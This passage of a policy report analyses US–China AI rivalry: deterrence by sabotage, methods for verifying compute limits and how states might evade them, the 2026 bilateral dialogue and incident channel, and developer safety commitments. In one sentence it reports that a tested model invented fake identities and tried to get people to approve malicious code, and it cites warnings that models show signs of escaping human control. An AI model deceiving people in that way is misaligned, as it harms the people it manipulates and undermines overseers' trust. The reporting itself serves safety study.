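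A large lead could also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, because a rival that succeeded would have them at its mercy and would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks could range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. If the threat is believable, trying to win alone is no longer worthwhile.

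Such sabotage depends on knowing when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find each other's progress harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms do not depend on any particular building, so attacks on data centres could delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Strong cyber defences might also leave missiles as the only way to stop a project. A state that wrongly believed its rival was hiding a breakthrough might then start a war by attacking an ordinary data centre.

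Analysts also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a state bidding for total dominance is the one using coercion, and that rivals who threaten sabotage are defending themselves. This disagreement is worrying because either side could sincerely believe its own version in a crisis.

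A lagging state has the strongest case for attacking if superintelligence would let its rival defeat even a nuclear-armed state. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* identifies this premise as the starting point of the mutual sabotage proposal. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon disputes a similar claim about AGI. He argues that no state could rely on AGI to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because the attacker could not rehearse it and the rival could use decoys or other means of delivery. If he is right, the laggard could still retaliate and would have much less reason to strike first. However, Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief in AGI's power could also start a war.

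In April 2025 Brundage and Werner thought that Beijing did not yet see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule. They warned that if that changed, Beijing might bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or attack weak points in the chip supply chain. This is a problem for MAIM, which requires governments to fear a rival's AI enough to threaten sabotage, but not so much that they attack too early. Openly racing for dominance would increase that fear.

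Experts also disagree about whether moving faster is safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed itself causes accidents, because competitors cut corners. Kreps's case depends heavily on openness, but racing states have strong reasons to keep secrets.

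Other researchers propose ways to make an attack less tempting that don't rely on threatening one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurances, along with greater resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's advances, whichever state reaches AGI first. A state that expects to survive coming second has less reason to race or to bomb the leading state, though a rival may mistake its preparations for plans to attack.

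### Inventing and adopting

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies reward the countries that spread them most widely through their economies, which may not be the countries that invented them. He therefore disputes an assumption behind much of the argument for racing, that the first state to build the best model gets most of the benefit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ding and Allan Dafoe draw on similar history in studying war and consider it rather unlikely that AI advances will quickly lead to military dominance.

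Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that AI has no finish line, unlike the races to build the atomic bomb and land on the moon. The Pentagon's slow switch away from Claude suggests that adoption takes time, so a rival with a slightly better model would not immediately have a better army.

If adoption matters more than invention, a state loses less by being beaten to an invention, so caution is easier. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states can sustain joint caution if the harm from a disaster is at least 1.6 times the value of winning and the loser gets nothing. If the loser gets 30 per cent of that value, the threshold drops to 0.8. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise start from a prisoner's dilemma, then reduce the value of racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone, so a state no longer gains by racing against a cautious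 rival.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the long-term winner will be whoever accumulates the most gains after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, a careful state can compete. But governments could also race to adopt AI, and one that rushed untested models into its hospitals and military headquarters would be neglecting safety too.

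The adoption argument is weakest when the adopter is an AI laboratory. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research at once, without waiting for factories to be rebuilt or soldiers to be retrained, and the leading laboratories already do so. If each model then greatly speeds up the development of the next, a lead of a few months could grow before the rest of the economy has adopted the first. Ding's history of electricity and engines is less reassuring here because those technologies did not do research. Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding suggests that in 2025 China was not acting as if it expected such a runaway lead, while American talk of winning a race to AGI makes sense mainly for people who do expect one.

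## Could rivals check that an agreed limit on AI is being kept?

A promise to be cautious does little to reassure a rival that cannot check it. In the two-state example above, each state preferred caution only if it thought the other was at least 60 per cent likely to be cautious too. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, could raise each state's confidence that the other is being cautious. Inspectors would have to find out where each country's AI chips are, what its data centres are computing, how large its training runs are and which models it has deployed.

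Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that each state declare its large data centres and the work done in them. Inspectors would then check that the declarations are true and complete. A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so closely monitoring known data centres achieves little if the state can do the same work in a hidden one.

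### Why inspectors would count chips

Chips are the easiest ingredient of a training run to track, because data and algorithms are intangible and electricity has many other uses. The number of chips a run needs is its total number of operations divided by the number one chip can perform in the time available. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹. Finishing a run at the limit in that time would take about 290,000 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast, so about 130,000 would be enough. These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Chips perform more operations a second at lower precision, so an agreement would have to define what counts as an operation.

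Developers seldom publish the size of their largest runs, but the capacity of the biggest data centres gives a rough guide. Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger implies that Colossus 2 has the capacity of nearly 1.2 million H100s. In 100 days, Colossus 2 could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, the same number as 510,000 B200s could. Horinger would need almost a year to perform 10²⁷ operations.

### Checks built into the chip

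Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement on its own. One layer uses the AI chips themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record what the chip runs and sign the record with a secret key, linking a finished model to the code and data that produced it. Because the record comes from inside the chip, this layer could expose a false declaration more precisely than any other. Chips could also require a regularly renewed licence to work, which would make hidden chips useless.

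To evade these checks, a state would have to break the chip's security, and researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' products. The United States would also have to trust Huawei's chips, and China would have to trust Nvidia's, although either could contain a secret back door. Looking for one could mean taking sample chips apart layer by layer under a microscope. Manufacturers often cannot fix a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

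Some of the technology is already on sale, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. However, a hostile state could probably defeat current versions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), built-in meters and off-switches are still at the research stage.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how timing a chip's replies to servers in known places could also help to prove where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server's request must have come from less than 150 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place.

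### Watching chips from outside

Inspectors could also use network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. They would compare the sample with the declared work, and a mismatch could reveal an undeclared job. A cheat might encrypt the data or send it by a route that avoids the tap.

A tap between individual chips would reveal the most, but its data would fill an ordinary hard drive within seconds, and manufacturers would have to redesign the connections. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks instead at the link between a data centre and the outside world, where there is much less to tap. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in under two years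 and then fit it to existing chips.

The third layer relies on physical sensors, such as power meters. Inspectors would estimate from the readings how much computing a site had done, and check that the declared jobs accounted for nearly all of it. The estimate is imprecise, because a chip may run at anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its theoretical maximum, depending on the job. A cheating site could also declare calculations it never ran and use the time for something else.

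In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and power draw. Their system distinguished AI training from other work with about 98 per cent accuracy, even when the operator tried to disguise the training. But the operator's own software reports those readings, so a dishonest operator could fake them.

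Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their system distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training produces a recognisable rhythm in the chip's power draw, which dips briefly each time the chip updates the model's weights.

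They then tried four ways of disguising training. The system caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of them. The fourth trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed the updates with ordinary use, which cut detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even a successful cheat would have needed more chips or more time.

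Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different kind of detector, which needs no examples of cheating. It learned what permitted work looks like on one H200 GPU and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This is good evidence that the idea works on one chip with a small model, but a treaty would involve far more chips. At the same error rate, 290,000 chips would produce about 33,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. An operator could also sabotage the method by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work for reference. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to a reference set of 340 completely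 hid one kind of cheating. The detector still detected undisguised training, so testing it on that would not have revealed the fault.

### Inspectors, informants and spies

The other three layers depend on people. In a whistleblower programme, employees would confidentially see some of their employer's declarations and tell inspectors if anything was false. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send staff to a building the inspectors control, with every visit the same length so that nobody can tell who talked. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a large project would be hard to keep secret. A government could still limit the project to a few loyal people. It would need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the research, although builders, technicians and suppliers would still know something.

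Interviews could expose violations even when employees try to hide them, because their false accounts may contradict each other. The questions would have to stay within an agreed scope to protect secrets, and a state could coach its employees. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowing and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, and their doubt is reasonable where a government can punish anyone who talks. Both methods have long been used in other fields and could start quickly.

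The sixth layer, national intelligence, is already in use. Spies, intercepted messages and hacking can uncover any kind of violation without the rival's permission. But a careful state can hide its work, and a government that discovers cheating may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its source.

Ordinary inspections could also begin at once if both governments agreed. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But it also lets inspectors learn more than they need to, which is the main reason rivals refuse inspections.

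### Proving a claim without showing the model

A developer might agree to prove how it trained a model but not to hand the model over. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights and the data without disclosing them. It then expresses the computation as equations and proves that they hold. Much of AI computation consists of multiplying numbers and adding the results, and a method called sumcheck can verify a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds. In each round, the checker picks a random number and the developer replies with a short formula that must agree with its previous answer. A developer that claimed a false total would almost certainly contradict itself.

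Checking a proof takes only seconds, but to produce one the developer has to process every intermediate value in the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for models far smaller than frontier ones, proving one step of further training takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the whole 10²⁷-operation run in 100 days would take 290 million H100s.

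Baker and colleagues had made a much higher estimate, that proving a model's output takes about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model normally. They assumed that one system took 803 seconds to prove a single token (a word or part of one). According to Xia and colleagues, those 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens, which would reduce the estimate to about 260 times. That is probably too low, because it compares proving that a model read a prompt with having it write text, which is slower than reading.

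The computation needed for proofs may be falling fast for some tasks. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, whose vendor says it proves 53 tokens a second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the computation needed for proofs about training by proving only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. That computation does not grow with the length of the training run, but the proof does not show how long the run was, so it could not be used to enforce a limit on the size of training runs.

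Another method takes less computing because inspectors repeat only part of the work. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen segments to check that the results nearly match. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the developer faked 5 per cent of them. Rerunning 60 gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one fake and uses 0.6 per cent of the original computing.

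Sampling works less well against a developer that joins two training runs and presents them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, and 60 samples would have a 0.6 per cent chance of hitting it. Inspectors would therefore also check every segment with tests that need little computing, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. They could require the developer to use its training data in a random order, so that it cannot prepare a misleading sequence. This does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

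The reruns would happen in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspectors would supply and guard the chips, while the developer would control what information leaves the building. Alternatively, the two sides could use confidential computing, a feature of some chips that runs an agreed test on encrypted material and releases only the result. The same feature could show that the model a company offers to the public is the one that passed a safety test. This check would also have to cover models a company uses only internally, which outsiders cannot test.

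### Hidden data centres

All these methods apply to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a data centre must be to escape outsiders' notice. A site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

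In one test, a computer program that searched satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10,000-chip figure largely on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a state trying to hide a site might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How much this matters depends on where the limit is set. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table applies the earlier calculation to that range.

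| Limit, in operations | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 290 days |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 8 years |

A secret site that satellites might miss would be almost useless for breaking the highest limit, but it could break the lowest in about three days.

Tracking AI chips from the factory would make it harder to equip hidden sites. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors would also need access to the Chinese factories that supply Huawei. But this tracking would miss chips that have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them, and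 they estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. These presumably include many smuggled chips.

### Spreading out, catching up and thinking longer

A state could also divide a training run between many small sites. Fifty-eight sites with 5,000 H100s each would have enough chips for the 10²⁷ run, and each would use only about 5 megawatts. The sites would have to exchange updates to the model constantly, so Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how much data can enter and leave each small group of chips. A full update to a model with a trillion weights is about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, whereas a page of text is a few kilobytes. A slow connection would therefore let the chips answer users' questions but make it impractical to train a large model across them. Inspectors would still have to find every site, which is why Scher and Thiergart would rather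 track chips than search for buildings.

More efficient algorithms are a slower problem but harder to solve. If developers could train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a run that once needed 290,000 chips would need 29,000. Governments could lower the limit to match, but the table shows that hidden sites could soon exceed the lower limit. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could block a given level of ability indefinitely. They think countries could instead use verification to monitor the most advanced models, which would give them time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

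A limit on training also doesn't cover computing done afterwards, when a model works for longer on each answer or a state runs thousands of copies at once. The sensors tested in 2026 can distinguish training from ordinary use, but Kimpson's detector treats any amount of ordinary use as permitted. The distinction is also becoming less useful, because developers increasingly have models generate material for further training, and a chip doing that looks much like one serving customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one closely monitored data centre so that inspectors could account for every copy. This would be much more intrusive than a cap on training runs.

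### Closed military sites

Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other inspect computers that hold intelligence files or war plans. An agreement could allow each side a fixed number of chips at closed sites. Inspectors would count the chips on delivery and watch from outside for extra cooling or power. With 30,000 H100s, an armed force would need more than two and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations.

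This would limit how large a model the military could train by itself, but not what it did with the chips. The military could still adapt a commercial model to plan attacks, which takes far less computing than training a large model. So inspectors might be able to verify a limit on the size of secret military AI projects, but they could not verify a ban on military AI.

### What rivals could check now

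| Promise | Could rivals check it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Build no new giant data centres | Mostly, from satellite pictures |
| Keep declared chips at declared sites | Yes, if inspectors can count them and install cameras |
| Own no more than a set number of chips | Only roughly, because so many existing chips are untraced |
| Train no model with more than 10²⁷ operations | Partly: secret single sites are unlikely to be big enough, but inspectors could not yet rule out false declarations or a run split between sites |
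| Train no model with more than 10²⁴ operations | No, because a few hundred chips are enough |
| Use declared chips only to run existing models | Not reliably, though tests on single chips are promising |
| Release only models that have passed agreed tests | Perhaps with a cooperative company, but not against a determined state |
| Keep AI out of military planning | No |

Governments could check whether the first two promises are being kept with methods they already have, provided they agreed to inspections. For most of the others, Scher and Thiergart expect the necessary technology to take years of research. Little money had gone into that research by early 2025. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for secure monitoring devices in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware. The total is less than the price of 500 H100 chips.

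## Which safety practices do the leading AI nations share?

The governments of the United States and China share a dialogue, a promised channel for reporting incidents and some broad statements about human control. They have not agreed to any limit on AI that inspectors would need to verify. Leading developers in both countries have separately made similar promises about testing their models and managing the risks.

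*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties recognise a common goal but pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Almost everything the United States and China share on AI safety is coordination. Academic research is the main exception. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers since 2017, including on AI safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

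### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

The United States and China first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and their officials held a dialogue devoted to it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues report that the presidents also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the White House's account of the meeting records only human control over the decision and a general commitment to develop military AI prudently. Under that wording, AI could still analyse radar data for the person making the decision.

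Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch talks between their governments, the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In July, Chow wrote in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that few details had emerged. Both governments had grown more concerned since April, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI was becoming at cyberattacks.

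The talks began on 20 September in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the discussion did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue and placed it under their existing trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The link to trade helps explain why the Treasury leads for the United States on AI, a subject far from its usual work.

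### Two versions of one agreement

Xi visited Washington later that week, and afterwards each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the passages on AI are nearly identical. Both lists announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version.

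The two governments' accounts also use different names for the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The difference has no practical effect, but it shows the risk of relying on one government's description of what both accepted.

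The larger problem is that neither version defines an incident, and Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Some Chinese officials seem to have noticed the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on people close to the Chinese negotiators. It listed three aims for the next round that would turn a telephone line into something close to a set of rules. The two sides would agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what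 information, and what should happen if a country fails to report one. They would also bring more countries into the discussion.

The Chinese and U.S. militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The article also lists the AI dialogue and channel among the eight outcomes. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

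### What Shenzhen added

On 10 November, Bessent gave a speech in New York about the coming talks between the United States and China. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up minimum guardrails, without defining them. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump had announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control.

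The most specific claim came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three very different ways. In the broadest version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In a narrower one, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the narrowest, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

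Suppose a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets. This satisfies the narrowest version because a human launched the attack, but it breaks the broadest because the drones decide whom to strike. Whether it satisfies the middle version depends on whether each strike counts as a major action. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Udinmwen adds that neither side has explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

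| Subject | Strongest form so far |
|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in the White House's account of the November 2024 meeting |
| A continuing AI dialogue | Written, in both governments' lists of September 2026 |
| A channel for AI incidents | Written, in the same two lists, with no definition of an incident |
| Crisis communication between the armed forces | A written promise to sign a memorandum |
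| Exchange of practices for testing models | Bessent's speech before the Shenzhen meeting |
| Human involvement in other military decisions | Bessent's television interview |

Neither government appears to have published any result from the dialogue's November round, and it is not clear whether officials met separately or counted the leaders' conversation as the round. None of the three Chinese aims has led to any publicly known result.

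### Trump's objection and Qiushi's warning

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Two days later, on the morning of Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed China agreed. He repeated his opposition to global regulation in Shenzhen, where Xi again called for human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

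Roytburg sees a mismatch between the administration's public position and its private diplomacy. The two can be read as consistent, because an incident channel does not require any American company to change what it builds, whereas a shared definition of unacceptable risk might. Trump's position therefore leaves room for exchanging information but very little for joint rules.

China says it wants almost the reverse. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could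 threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

The essay is rare evidence of how much danger China's leaders see in AI. Party journals do not print such claims casually. However, the essay is not a binding commitment, and global rules would also benefit a country that is behind in AI.

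### What developers promise

The most common practice among frontier developers is to publish a safety framework. The developer names the abilities it fears, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests new models against these thresholds and promises stronger safeguards for any that cross one. OpenAI used this kind of process to find that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity.

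Much of the common vocabulary comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to identify and manage severe risks, to set thresholds in advance above which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish how they would do so. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies can keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

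One of the original signatories, Zhipu, is Chinese. Other Chinese developers have signed a domestic counterpart, a set of voluntary safety commitments issued by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Bucknall and colleagues report that 17 companies signed in the first batch in 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent among the signatories in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). The companies promised to maintain safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research.

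These promises overlap with the Seoul ones on testing and organisation. The greatest difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to stop if they cannot make a model safe enough. The closest Chinese equivalent is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. It proposes "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. But it is a template for other developers to adopt, so publishing it did not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

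The leading nations differ more on outside testing. Since 2023, China has required developers to complete a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, but the official criteria mostly concern content, including political content. American developers have no such general duty, though several let government institutes test their models. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, the model invented fake identities and tried to get real people to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both published accounts of this behavior, which gave other developers a specific failure to look for.

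Some American practices are becoming state law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). New York will require such reports within 72 hours from January 2027.

At the US federal level, developers' commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, three days after the summit results came out, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors at least a month before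 the deadline for the standards, which makes the choice matter more.

| Practice | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The leading companies publish them, and California requires it | Zhipu promised one in Seoul, and a state-backed laboratory has published a model framework |
| Testing before release | Mostly voluntary, and concerned with dangerous abilities | Compulsory for many public chatbots, and concerned mostly with content |
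| Internal safety teams | Six companies promised them under the Accord | Signatories of the 2024 commitments promised them |
| Outside auditors | The same six companies promised to hire them by 31 December | The 2024 commitments, as Singer summarises them, do not include them |

American and Chinese developers already test their models and employ people to manage the risks, but nobody has arranged for them to compare results. A developer in one country cannot tell from the promise of a company in the other how hard that company tried to make its model misbehave.

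### How to help a rival's safety but not its army

Governments have shared safety technology with enemies before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

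AI safety research is harder to separate in this way. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved but also more useful. Bucknall and colleagues therefore assess possible areas of cooperation against four risks: the work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. The table summarizes their discussion.

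| Area | Better AI for everyone | Gains for the rival | Exposed secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Unlikely in most cases | Possible if a method reveals unknown properties of a model | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | Hidden back doors |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely if they record existing knowledge | Small | Small if they avoid security details | No direct route, though a state could bend standards in its favour |
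| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because tools have many uses | Limited, because each side can see the other's use | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computers, or tampering |
| Joint evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible through methods that bring out hidden abilities | High for cyber or weapons tests | Possible where testers get privileged access |

They judge that countries can cooperate more easily on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule out the last two. They are ranking research on verification methods, not inspections, which can reveal a lot. Engineers can develop a power sensor together without visiting each other's military data centres. To reduce the risk of back doors, they suggest developing the technology in public and paying people to find flaws. Rules can also limit what a method reveals.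 Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Protocols are the most practical starting point, because the work is mostly writing down what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest, for example, a common definition of an AI incident, which the new channel needs, and common standards for protecting model weights. Each country would keep its defences secret, but both would benefit if terrorists found it harder to steal a frontier model from either.

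Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices covers both protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues consider easier to share, and evaluations, which they consider harder. On protocols, the two governments could safely agree that developers should test models for help with biological weapons before release, have people outside the development team do the testing, and repeat it after major changes. Evaluations are more sensitive because the methods testers use to bring out a model's full ability can also directly improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' answers on many tasks and later became part of how some developers set up their products. A detailed test of weapons skills would also give a rival a way to measure its progress towards those skills.

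### A warning, worked through

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the 2024 proposal mentioned earlier, outlines a system for reporting dangerous AI abilities within the United States. ("Dual-use" has the wider sense here.) Whoever discovers such an ability, usually a developer, would report it to a central coordinator in or near the government. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to those who can respond, such as software companies and public agencies, to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability spreads.

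Before a warning went to a rival, the coordinator would also have to decide what information may leave the country. For example, an American developer testing an unreleased model on a sealed network might find that the model can shut down, without human help, a common type of industrial controller used by water plants in both the United States and China. A useful message to Beijing might look like this.

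| Question | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | It can disable this type of controller | The exploit and the exact flaw |
| How strong is the evidence? | It succeeded repeatedly on real equipment in a laboratory | The instructions, tools and extra training that brought out the ability |
| Could anyone else use it? | The developer knows of no theft, but expects other models to catch up within months | The model's weights and training methods, and any intelligence about other countries' models |
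| What should defenders do? | Take the controllers off the internet, and install the manufacturer's repair when it comes out | A list of American plants that have not done so |
| What happens next? | A named contact, and a time for the next message | Plans for retaliation if someone attacks first |

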